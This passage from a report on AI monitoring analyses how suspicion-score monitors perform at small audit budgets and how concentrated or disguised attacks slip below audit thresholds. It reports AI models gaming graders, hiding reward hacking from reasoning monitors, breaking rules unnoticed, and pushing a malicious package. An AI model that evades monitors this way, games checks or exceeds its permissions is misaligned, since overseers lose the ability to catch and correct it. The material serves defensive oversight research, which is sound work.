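If there are ten failures, cutting the audit budget by nine tenths barely lowers the chance of auditing at least one of them with monitor A, because each failure still has a 46% chance of being audited. With monitor B, the chance falls from near certainty to about two in three. If there is only one failure, the power is T(b), so the same cut lowers it from 60% to 46% with A and from 30% to 10% with B.

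How much extra audits help also depends on the shape of the ROC curve. Increasing the number of audits from 100 to 1,000 catches, on average, 1.4 more of the ten failures with monitor A and two more with monitor B. Monitor A catches more failures at both audit levels, but its curve rises so slowly after the first few audits that doubling its true-positive rate would take 512 times as many audits. Its users would probably gain more from a second source of information than from more auditors.

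### Partial AUC and logarithmic axes

The most direct way to compare monitors is to report T(b) at the auditors' actual budget. If the budget may change, a *partial AUC*, the area under the ROC curve between two chosen false-positive rates, covers a range of small budgets. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) traces the measure to medicine, where a screening test needs a very low false-positive rate.

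Dividing the partial area by the width of the range gives the average true-positive rate over that range, which is easier to interpret. From 0 to 1%, the average is 54% for monitor A, 21% for monitor B and 1.4% for monitor C, compared with 0.5% for random selection, even though the three monitors have identical AUCs. But an average can still hide differences within the range. Monitor C's average is almost three times that of random selection, although it does worse than random selection in the first fifth of the range. Anyone with a 0.1% budget therefore needs to stop the range at 0.1%.

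A plot shows more if its axes are logarithmic. On an ordinary ROC plot 20 centimetres wide, the first 1% of false-positive rates takes up two millimetres and the first 0.1% a fifth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, each tenfold step takes a quarter of the width, so half the plot covers budgets of 1% and below. If both axes are logarithmic, uniform sampling appears as a straight diagonal line, and a monitor's height above it shows its lift. Monitor A's curve is a straight line with a gentler slope, while Monitor C's starts far below the diagonal and crosses it at 0.2%. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a monitor that catches nothing at a given budget has no point there.

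Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting such plots together with the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and privacy researchers have largely done so. *LeakBoost* (2026) evaluates a newer membership inference attack mainly by detection at low false-positive rates and partial AUC, and treats the full AUC as supplementary.

Some evidence suggests that AUC is less misleading in practice than these examples imply. Škvára and colleagues compared four standard anomaly detectors on test data built from 36 public datasets. The detectors' average order was the same whether they were ranked by AUC or by the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Choosing a detector and its settings by AUC lost an average of 2.4% of the best achievable true-positive rate at that false-positive rate, compared with 0.9% when choosing by partial AUC up to a 5% false-positive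 rate. When 5% of the training data consisted of anomalies, the losses were 5.2% and 1.1%. The researchers conclude that badly misshapen curves are probably rare, though they cannot rule them out.

So AUC is an acceptable guide for narrowing a long list of detectors at a 1% budget. But the experiment did not go below 1%, and the security specialists whom Škvára and colleagues consulted put the tolerable false-positive rate at about 0.01% or less. Monitor C is still better than chance at 1%, so a test that stopped there would have missed its worst behaviour.

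Developers can also train a monitor to maximise the partial AUC. Gao tried this with a monitor that reads a small language model's internal activity and predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Training for false-positive rates up to 10% lowered the full AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% budget it raised detection from 78% to 81% and reduced false alarms. A version trained for a 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%. Gao had seen the test results before trying the idea and presents it as a diagnostic. The 10% result still shows that a monitor can improve at a given budget even when its full AUC falls.

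### Clearing benign outputs from the top of the list

Small audits depend on the top of the list, so removing benign outputs from the top can help more than raising the scores of failures in general. Suppose the developers of monitor B find a feature shared by half of the benign outputs in its top 2%, and train the monitor to give those outputs ordinary scores. Only 1% of benign outputs now pass the cutoff that 2% used to pass. A 1% budget therefore catches the same share of failures as a 2% budget did before, and T(1%) rises from 30% to 40%.

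Only one benign output in a hundred has moved, so the AUC rises only from 0.900 to about 0.906. To reach 40% by making failures look more suspicious, the developers would have to raise every failure's score by 0.27 standard deviations, which would raise the AUC to 0.93. Monitor C gains even more from the same halving, as its T(1%) rises from 3.7% to 10.7%. Monitor A gains least, from 60% to 65%, because its curve is already nearly flat there.

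A monitor's AUC can also improve without helping a small audit catch more failures. If every failure that monitor B ranks below the 1% cutoff moved up to just below it, the AUC would rise from 0.90 to 0.99, but a 1% audit would still catch the same number of failures.

Auditors can look for benign outputs to clear among the false alarms from past audits, since they have already read them and know why they are harmless. But a monitor that learns to give low scores to security testing may also give a low score to a real attack that resembles it. In the example with 200 security tests, the auditors could instead move the tests to a separate list, read ten of them at random, and spend the other 90 audits on the rest of the outputs. Monitor B would then catch between 9% and 10% of the failures in the main list, instead of none. A failure among the security tests would have a 5% chance of being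 audited, 50 times its chance if auditors read a random 0.1% of all outputs.

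## How well do current monitors perform at small audit budgets, and how precisely is that known?

Tests of AI monitors often report a true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5% or 10%. At those rates, people would have to read 5,000 to 10,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the running example. There is less evidence at 1%, and many test sets have too few benign outputs to measure performance at false-positive rates much lower than that.

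### Results at 5% and 10%

Pramod and colleagues' misuse-monitoring benchmark, published in October 2026, contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents and covers two threats. In a *decomposition attack*, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers took the tasks from earlier datasets and used a single language model, Google's Gemma 4, to generate the agents' replies and the simulated results of their actions.

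The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Most consist of a language model and a prompt asking it to rate messages for suspicion from 1 to 10, and a transcript's score is its highest rating. For each configuration, they looked for the score threshold that caught the most harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10% of benign ones. Gemma 4 also served as the main monitor. With ten of its 14 prompts, it could meet the 10% limit on decomposition attacks, and it caught 78% to 96% of those attacks. With the best prompt for prompt injection, it caught 99.7% of the attacks.

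Those detection rates are high, but the benchmark's 10% limit is far looser than most human audit budgets. OpenAI's alerts covered at most about 0.01% of its coding transcripts, a thousand times less. *PSA*, a short post for alignment researchers, asks them to report true-positive rates at stricter false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

The choice of monitor can matter enormously even at 5% and 10%. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service transcripts from a benchmark that checks the database after each task. In 616 of them, the agent told the customer that a job was done, such as a refund, when the database showed that it was not. Advani compared a simple detector, which learns from labelled transcripts which words and phrases accompany false claims, with language models that read each transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded.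 The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets:

| Share of transcripts flagged | False claims caught by the trained detector | False claims caught by the strongest judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% (43–59%) | 6% (3–10%) |
| 10% | 72% (63–80%) | 13% (8–17%) |
| 20% | 89% (82–95%) | 25% (18–31%) |

The judge did little better than a random draw, which would catch 5%, 10% and 20%. Advani attributes this to confident language. Judges rated a transcript as more complete if the agent used words such as "successfully", whether or not it had completed the task.

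However, the table exaggerates the gap. False claims made up 7% of the detector's test set and about 45% of the judge's, calculated by multiplying the flag rate by the share of flagged transcripts that were false claims, then dividing by the share of false claims caught. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of transcripts could therefore have caught only about 22% of the false claims in the judge's test set.

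False-positive rates allow a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common failures are. At the 10% flag rate, the detector still did far better, catching 72% of false claims at a false-positive rate of about 5%, while the judge caught 13% at about 8%. At the 5% flag rate, the detector's false-positive rate was about 1.5%, so if false claims were rare, auditing about 1.5% of transcripts would catch about half of them, a lift of 34.

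The five judge models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) also found an advantage for trained detectors. A language-model judge caught 73% of malicious agent sessions with a 7.3% false-positive rate, while three trained detectors caught 92% to 99% under a 5% limit. The researchers set those limits on the same sessions they used to measure detection, so the results may be optimistic.

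### Monitors that cannot reach a small budget

Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because it was the loosest common limit at which most configurations had a usable threshold. They tested Gemma 4 with its three main prompts on both threats. At a 2% limit, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold because too many benign transcripts were tied at the top score.

The worst of the three was a prompt that shows the monitor the whole conversation and asks whether the tasks have malicious intent. Its AUC was 0.96 on decomposition attacks but 0.52 on prompt injection, where no threshold brought the false-positive rate below 63%. The benign transcripts in the injection test also contain the attacker's instructions, but the agent refuses to follow them. This monitor gave the instructions high scores whether or not the agent obeyed them. When the researchers asked the same model to rate the agent's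 latest action instead, its AUC rose to 0.985 on prompt injection and fell by only 0.008 on decomposition attacks.

Auditors could still sample randomly from the tied transcripts, but they would gain little over sampling uniformly from all transcripts. Because 63% of benign transcripts have the top score, the lift at a small budget cannot exceed 1/0.63, or about 1.6.

A yes-or-no monitor has the same problem, because all the outputs it flags are tied. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, gave 22 language models 3,010 AI answers, half of them misbehaviour and half benign answers to matching tasks. The misbehaviour included insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, and gaming a test. Yang and colleagues give detailed results for four of the models:

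| Monitor | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Lift when auditors draw from flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 36% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 41% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 32% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 39% | 1.8 |

A 1% audit drawn from the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged would catch only 2.4% of failures. When the prompt also required evidence for each verdict, Gemini's true-positive rate rose to 93%, but its false-positive rate rose to 58% and the lift fell to 1.6. A developer who looked only at missed failures would have thought the new prompt was better.

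Some of the other models, including Grok-4-Fast, raised far fewer false alarms, so their lift may be much higher. The test also does not show how well the models could rank the answers they flagged. If they gave graded scores, T(1%) might be far above 2.4%.

A software fault can also produce many tied scores. Pramod and colleagues found that one monitor's AUC dropped from 0.967 to 0.500 when they left its model's reasoning mode on, because the model reached its output limit before giving a score. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and developers can check that number without knowing which outputs are failures.

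### Error rates near 1%

Google has tested monitors at budgets closer to those of human auditors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes *activation probes*, small classifiers applied to a model's internal state as it processes a prompt. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they need little extra compute because the model computes its internal state anyway. When setting the threshold, the researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

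| Test prompts | Google's selected probe | Simpler attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benign prompts flagged* | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Short legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 10.1% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations | 11.5% | 3.3% | 19.7% |
| *Attacks caught* | | | |
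| Short requests | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 97% | 12% | 94% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 74% | 64% | 86% |
| Known jailbreaks | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| Requests that a model disguised as stories | 58% | 57% | 79% |

The selected probe catches 91% of short attacks while flagging 0.7% of ordinary prompts. That is much better than monitor B, the middle of the three invented monitors with an AUC of 0.90, which catches 30% at a 1% budget. But the probe's false-positive rate depends heavily on the mix of benign prompts. If 5% of 100,000 short prompts were legitimate security questions, the probe would flag about 1,000 benign prompts, a third of them security questions.

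These figures cover prompts that people send to a model in one field of misuse, not an agent's own actions or code. Kramár and colleagues report each classifier at a single threshold, so the results do not show what a 0.1% audit would catch. They also say their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting to the monitor. Google still considered the probes good enough to use in its public Gemini products.

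### How many test cases a small budget needs

If a monitor's true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the chance that none of 3,000 independent benign outputs scores above the threshold is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A test with no false alarms among 3,000 benign outputs therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.1%, which is not enough to support a claim of 0.01%.

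Gao uses the same calculation to find the smallest number of benign cases that can certify a threshold. For a false-positive limit α and 95% confidence, the number must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α):

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Benign cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

With only this many benign cases, the threshold has to be the highest benign score in the sample, so a developer who wants a less strict threshold needs more cases. One of Gao's tests had 23 benign cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit. The decomposition test by Pramod and colleagues had 525 benign transcripts for evaluation, of which 1% is about five transcripts and 0.1% is about half a transcript.

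Known failures are usually even scarcer. Suppose a monitor catches 15 of 50 test failures at the threshold for a 1% budget. The estimate of T(1%) is 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 45%, so the lift could be anywhere from 18 to 45. If three independent failures were present in live use, the audit power could be anywhere from 45% to 83%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 320 test failures.

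A perfect score on a small test leaves similar uncertainty. The software in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which finds unauthorised AI agents on company computers, detected all 12 agents in one test and raised no false alarms on nine benign workloads. The interval for its true-positive rate starts at 74%, and its false-positive rate could be as high as 34%. Gao's monitor that caught none of 38 unsafe cases could have a true detection rate of up to 9%.

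The interval from 18% to 45% assumes that the developer knows exactly which score 1% of benign outputs exceed. In practice, that threshold is an estimate too. Li and Yu show that an error in it affects the estimated true-positive rate in proportion to the slope of the ROC curve. For separate, independent samples of failures and benign outputs, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

√[ T(1 − T)/n₁ + r² b(1 − b)/n₀ ],

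where n₁ is the number of failures, n₀ the number of benign outputs and r the slope at budget b.

Monitor B's curve has a slope of 13 at a 1% budget, so a small error in the threshold has a large effect. With 50 failures, the first term alone gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Estimating the threshold from 3,000 benign outputs raises the standard error to only 6.9 points, but using 300 outputs raises it to 9.9. At a 0.1% budget, the slope is 52. Li and Yu warn that the usual estimates of the slope become unreliable this far into the tail, and develop a separate method for estimating it there.

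All these formulas assume independent test cases. In the misuse benchmark, the 1,881 harmful injection transcripts come from 947 combinations of a task and an attack, which use only 97 user tasks. Pramod and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual transcripts, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, the interval for Gemma 4 with its simplest prompt, which caught 78% of decomposition attacks at the 10% limit, extends down to zero because 12% of the resampled datasets had no threshold that met the limit.

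### Extrapolating beyond the highest scores

Suppose a developer has scores for 10,000 benign outputs and wants the threshold that only 0.01% of benign outputs would exceed. On average, only one output in the sample would score above it, so counting gives a very poor estimate of the threshold. The developer can instead extrapolate using extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes.

The method, called *peaks over threshold*, uses only the highest scores. The developer picks a high score u that a share q of the benign outputs exceed, then fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. For many common distributions, these amounts approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution when u is high enough. The false-positive rate at a score of u + y is then about

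q × (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. Very high scores remain fairly common if ξ is positive, but the scores have a maximum if ξ is negative. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes q × e^(−y/β), an exponential decline.

Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, apply the method to the opposite tail. They want classifiers that miss almost no positive cases, such as cancers, when too few cases are known to measure such a small miss rate directly. The same logic works for high benign scores. Their rule of thumb is to fit the curve to the highest √n of n scores, which would be 100 of the developer's 10,000, so q is 1%. If the fitted ξ is zero, the threshold for a 0.01% false-positive rate is 4.6β above u.

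With 100 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the true value could plausibly be 0.2 or −0.2. At 0.2, about 38 of 100,000 benign outputs would score above the threshold instead of the intended ten. At −0.2, almost none would, and the threshold would be needlessly strict.

Extrapolation also assumes that scores beyond the observed range continue the pattern of those just below it, which the sample cannot confirm. The analysis by Gruffaz and colleagues requires the tail to approach the Pareto shape quickly. They note that some familiar distributions, such as the log-normal, do not meet this condition, and they describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario.

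This assumption is hard to rely on for AI work, which mixes many kinds of task. A kind that makes up 0.02% of benign outputs has a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. If outputs of that kind scored higher than all others, as the legitimate security tests did in the earlier example, no curve fitted to the other outputs would predict their scores. The method also fails when thousands of outputs share the maximum score, because there is no tail to fit.

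Gao does not extrapolate, and reports no result when there are too few benign cases to certify a threshold. A developer with plenty of live traffic can do better by scoring ten million live outputs and finding the threshold that 1,000 of them exceed. When failures are rare, almost all of these outputs are benign, so nobody has to label them, and a few failures among them would barely move the threshold. The developer still needs enough realistic failures to estimate how many would score above the threshold.

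### When live outputs differ from the test

Confidence intervals account for chance variation in a sample, but not for differences between the failures in a test and those in real work. Researchers had to construct many of the failures in these tests. Yang and colleagues added cues to prompts to tempt models into cheating, and kept cases of gaming only if both annotators agreed on them. Such failures may be easier to recognise than subtle ones in real work. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmark do not show that a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary.

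Monitors often transfer badly from one kind of failure to another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on new examples fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But after this training it missed 86% of cases in which a model gamed a coding test. Advani's detector had an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks from the same businesses. When Advani trained it on airline transcripts and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUC averaged about 0.67. The AUC of a simpler version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new business.

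Small audits are especially sensitive to differences between test failures and real ones. If real failures scored half a standard deviation lower than the test failures, monitor B's AUC would fall from 0.90 to 0.82. Its true-positive rate would fall from 30% to 16% at a 1% budget, and from 10% to 4% at 0.1%. With 50 test failures, an interval around the 30% estimate would run from 18% to 45%, which excludes the true rate of 16%.

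Benign outputs can change too, which can raise the false-positive rate. In one of Gao's tests, 100 benign cases were enough to certify that a threshold kept the false-positive rate below 10%, but 14 of the 75 benign cases in the test data (18.7%) exceeded that threshold. The probability of so many by chance was under 0.2%, so the two sets of cases almost certainly differed. One of the probe designs that Google rejected flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of very long ones. Pramod and colleagues wrote transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts.

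Unlike auditors with a fixed threshold, those who always read the top 1% would see no change in their workload. They would read more benign outputs and catch fewer failures, but might not notice unless they compared the scores and kinds of output at the top of the list with those from earlier weeks.

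## Why can a weak monitor miss a concentrated attack entirely?

A *concentrated attack* places intentional harm in one or a few outputs instead of spreading it over many. Suppose someone has secretly trained a coding model to cause 1,000 hours of repair work among the 100,000 outputs in the running example. It could plant 1,000 small faults that each take an hour to fix, or one back door that takes 1,000 hours to clean up. A random audit of 1,000 outputs would almost certainly include at least one of the small faults but would have only a 1% chance of including the back door.

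Score-targeted auditing also has only one chance to catch the back door, because the output containing it gets a single suspicion score. If that score is below the threshold, nobody reads the output and the audit misses the whole attack.

The actions in a single transcript can do serious damage even when nobody planned an attack. Of the security incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026, the one that most concerned the company was a determined effort by Claude Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the site where programmers get most of their Python software. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

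### One failure

If there is only one failure, audit power equals T(b), so score-targeted auditing beats uniform sampling whenever T(b) exceeds b. That is not hard at a 1% budget. Of the three invented monitors with an AUC of 0.90, Monitor C is the weakest at small budgets, yet its T(1%) is 3.7%. Using its scores makes auditors nearly four times as likely to audit the back door as uniform sampling would, but they still miss it about 96% of the time. With Monitor B, whose T(1%) is 30%, they miss it 70% of the time.

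A mediocre monitor may be good enough when an attack consists of many failures. If T(1%) is 30%, nine failures with independent scores give an audit power of 96%. To reach the same power against one failure, the monitor would need a T(1%) of 96%.

Spreading an attack across several outputs does not always make it easier to catch, though. A decomposition attack, for example, gives auditors more outputs to find, but the monitor may give each one a lower suspicion score because it looks harmless on its own.

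### Many failures with the same score

The formula for audit power, 1 − (1 − T)^k, multiplies the k failures' chances of being missed, which is correct only if their scores are independent. If the failures are all copies of one faulty piece of code and the monitor gives every copy the same score, either all of them score above the threshold or none does. The power is then T, whether there are ten copies or 10,000.

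A T(1%) of 30% can therefore describe two different monitors. One might give every failure a 30% chance of scoring above the threshold. Another might always catch three kinds of failure out of ten and never catch the other seven. Both would score about 30% on a test with an even mix of the ten kinds, and both are equally likely to catch a single failure of unknown kind. But if one kind of failure keeps recurring, only the first monitor becomes more likely to have caught it each time.

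Uniform sampling keeps gaining power as failures multiply, because each output's chance of selection has nothing to do with its score. It overtakes score-targeted auditing when 1 − (1 − b)^k exceeds T, which happens when

k > ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − b).

At a 1% budget, the crossing points are as follows:

| T(1%) | Power against any number of identical failures | Number at which uniform sampling overtakes |
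|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (monitor C) | 3.7% | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 11 |
| 30% (monitor B) | 30% | 36 |
| 60% (monitor A) | 60% | 92 |

For a weak monitor, the crossing point is close to the lift. With monitor C, a random draw becomes the better choice at four identical failures. A smaller budget raises the crossing point for a monitor that performs well at the top of its list. Cutting the budget to 0.1% raises monitor B's crossing point from 36 to about 106, because the cut weakens random sampling more than it weakens targeting.

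Real failures will usually be somewhere between identical and independent. To see what partial similarity does, suppose that monitor B's failure scores keep the same bell-shaped distribution but are correlated with one another. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance in the scores comes from something all the failures have in common. The chance of auditing at least one failure at a 1% budget is then:

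| Correlation between failures' scores | 10 failures | 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 61% |
| 1 (identical) | 30% | 30% |
| *Uniform sampling* | 9.6% | 63% |

A moderate correlation between the failures' scores reduces the auditors' power somewhat, but targeting still does much better than uniform sampling. With 100 failures, uniform sampling does better only when the scores are nearly identical. Several kinds of failure help targeting for the same reason. If 50 failures come in two unrelated kinds, each with one shared score, targeting's power is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, compared with 39.5% for uniform sampling.

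Training can give a model many failures with a single cause. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. This model cheated on graded tasks in general. It behaved no worse than the ordinary model on ethics tests that did not involve grading. But it would do things it otherwise refused to do if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

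A monitor that is poor at recognising the kind of cheating used in a concentrated attack could miss nearly all of it. On a test set split evenly between insecure code and gamed coding tests, the small monitor that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code would have missed 86% of the gaming but still had a respectable-looking overall true-positive rate of 57%.

### Below the threshold

Suppose a faulty automated job produces one bad output a day. If auditors read 1% of all outputs at random, each bad output has a 1% chance of being audited, even if all the earlier ones were missed. The auditors therefore have a 30% chance of reading at least one of them within 36 days and a 97% chance within a year. If they instead read the 1% with the highest suspicion scores, and the job's outputs score below the threshold, the chance after a year is still zero.

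An output that scores below the threshold won't normally be audited later either, because each day brings another 100,000 outputs and the auditors use their 1,000 audits on the highest-scoring new ones. It can still be audited if someone scores the archive again with a different monitor or searches for it after an incident.

Records from a score-targeted audit cannot show that the monitor missed an attack, because every failure in them scored above the threshold. A true-positive rate calculated from those failures alone would be 100% for any monitor. If the developers then train the next monitor on the audited outputs, it will learn from the kinds of failure that the old one could already recognise.

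In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), the computational scientist William Press analysed a related problem in airport-style security, where the same people return repeatedly. He showed that screening people in proportion to their probability of being an offender is no more efficient than choosing them at random, because the extra screenings go mostly to the same innocent people who happen to look suspicious.

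Suppose exactly one of N people is the offender, person i is the offender with probability pᵢ, and a share qᵢ of the screenings goes to person i. If the screeners keep no record of whom they have cleared, finding person i takes 1/qᵢ screenings on average, so the expected number of screenings needed to find the offender is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over all N people. This sum is N whether every qᵢ is 1/N or every qᵢ equals pᵢ. It is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

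The same jobs, accounts and agents produce AI outputs repeatedly, though each output appears only once. Suppose one of 1,000 scheduled AI jobs has a fault that shows in everything it produces. Ten suspicious jobs each have a 5% chance of being the faulty one, and the other 990 share the remaining 50% equally.

| How auditors choose the next job to check | Average number of checks to find the fault |
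|---|---|
| Always one of the ten most suspicious | No finite average: half the time they never find it |
| In proportion to suspicion, with no record of past checks | 1,000 |
| At random, with no record | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of suspicion, with no record | about 600 |
| From most to least suspicious, checking each job once | about 256 |

The auditors do best by following the suspicion scores and keeping a record of what they have already cleared, so Press's result does not show that suspicion is useless. They do worst if they return to the same ten jobs every time.

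### Failures that look ordinary

Developers estimate T(b) by testing a monitor on known failures, so the estimate is an average over those failures. It will be too high if the failures in live use look unusually innocent.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a model has ten equally common kinds of failure and its monitor catches three. The developers see those three in their audits and fix them. The monitor's T(b) is now zero for the remaining failures, although it would still catch 30% of the failures in the original test. Automated checks that run before the audit have a similar effect, because they remove the failures that are easiest to recognise.

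Even mild selection can remove a monitor's advantage over uniform sampling. If a failure is the lowest-scoring of four equally plausible ones with independent scores, it scores above monitor B's audit threshold only if all four would. The probability of that is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, which is less than the 1% chance under uniform sampling. With monitor A, the failure has to be the lowest of nine for the chance to fall to 1%, while with monitor C, the lowest of two is enough to bring it well below 1%. Selection makes less difference if the scores are correlated, as they probably would be for several versions of the same mistake.

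*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* documents one such ordinary-looking failure. In an official tutorial from Google and Kaggle, a platform for data scientists, an agent running on Gemini 3 broke an explicit rule without anyone trying to provoke it. The agent called the right tool and gave a correct answer that appeared to follow the rules, so checking the result or the procedure would not have caught the violation, which went unnoticed in the published tutorial.

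### The best guarantee against an attacker

Suppose an attacker knows exactly how the auditors choose outputs and can give a failure any suspicion score. For each score s, the auditors set an audit rate a(s), the chance that they read an output with that score. Because nearly all outputs are benign, the budget requires the average of a(s) over benign outputs to be about b.

The attacker picks the score with the lowest audit rate. That rate cannot exceed the average rate, b, so the auditors cannot guarantee more than a chance of b of auditing the attack. To guarantee even that much, they have to sample uniformly, using the same rate at every score that benign outputs receive, because a higher rate at one score means a lower rate at another.

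Score-targeted auditing checks every output that scores above the threshold and none below it, so it guarantees no chance of catching this attacker. Even if the attacker places 100 failures below the threshold, it will miss them all, while uniform sampling would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

For a single failure, however, the guarantee from random selection is worth very little. If an audit team that can check 1% of outputs switches from random selection to selection by suspicion score, its chance of missing a single failure by an attacker who can disguise anything rises from 99% to 100%. The team loses one percentage point of detection against that attacker and may gain 30 or 60 points against every other failure. The guarantee becomes valuable when ordinary-looking failures recur, which is a reason to consider reserving some audits for random selection.

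### What an attacker cannot disguise

If an attacker cannot make some harmful outputs look benign and can reach only some scores with them, auditors can concentrate on outputs with those scores. This raises their guarantee from b to b divided by the share of benign outputs with scores in that range, up to 100%.

In the example of the invented monitor that distinguishes four kinds of code change, suppose a working back door must be one of three kinds: a change that handles passwords and opens a network connection, one that switches off a test, or one that alters many files at once. These three kinds make up 6% of benign outputs. With a 1% budget, auditors can read one in six outputs of these kinds, chosen at random, so an attacker has at least a 16.7% chance of being caught whichever kind they choose.

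Auditing outputs in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, catches 30% of the typical mix of failures instead of about 8%, but it catches no attacker who chooses to alter many files. Which method is better depends on how likely the auditors think such an attacker is.

A strong monitor leaves an attacker few benign outputs to hide among. If every harmful output had to score in the top 1%, auditing that 1% would catch all of them. That may be impossible in some fields. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks for their tests partly because harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending computer systems, and somewhat resemble the even more common requests for coding help.

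An attacker may also have to do less harm in order to look ordinary. Suppose that under score-targeted auditing, a conspicuous attack would cause 1,000 hours of damage and has a 60% chance of being audited, while a well-disguised version would cause 100 hours and has no chance of being audited. If an audit prevents all the damage, the conspicuous attack is still the more harmful of the two, causing 400 hours on average. Under a 1% random audit, it would cause 990. Score-targeted auditing therefore reduces the worst expected damage by more than half here, even though it never catches the disguised attack. If the disguised version could do the full 1,000 hours of damage, this benefit would disappear.

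Difficult attacks may be especially hard for an AI to hide from a monitor that reads its reasoning. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, starts from the idea that a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed at a hard enough task, so the relevant information must be in the text. It notes that people might not be able to understand that text, although in practice models tend to reason in ordinary language. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety documents for Google's model of that name, reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. An attack that needs little reasoning would not have this drawback.

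### Do AI systems choose their outputs this way?

The worst-case argument assumes an attacker who wants to cause harm, knows roughly how the monitor scores outputs, and can shape the output to score low. People who misuse AI may well meet all three conditions, since they can try many requests and see which ones succeed. An AI model, however, usually cannot see its monitor's scores. If it cannot predict them either, its failures should score about as high as other failures of the same kind, and the measured T(b) is a fair estimate.

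The best-documented misbehaviour so far does not look like careful concealment. Claude Mythos 5 discussed its situation openly in its reasoning while it tried to upload the malicious package. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the company's overview.

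These are weak grounds for ruling the behaviour out. A model that does not evade monitoring may still be able to. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model was approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness at which it might undermine human oversight without further safeguards. Tests of a model's inclinations are also limited. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains that many test scenarios are unrealistic and that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. To reduce the problem, Google's researchers build "honeypots", realistic tasks that give the model an opportunity to do something it would have no reason to do if it were simply doing its job, such as tampering with a monitor. A model that recognised a honeypot could still behave well in it and differently elsewhere.

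### How training can hide failures from a monitor

Training can also make failures look ordinary without any plan on the model's part. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some outputs and penalise others, and the model gradually produces more of what earned reward. If the penalty depends on something a monitor can see, training favours any change that avoids it, whether the model stops the bad behaviour or continues it without the visible sign.

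Dragan and Popa describe a case in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.

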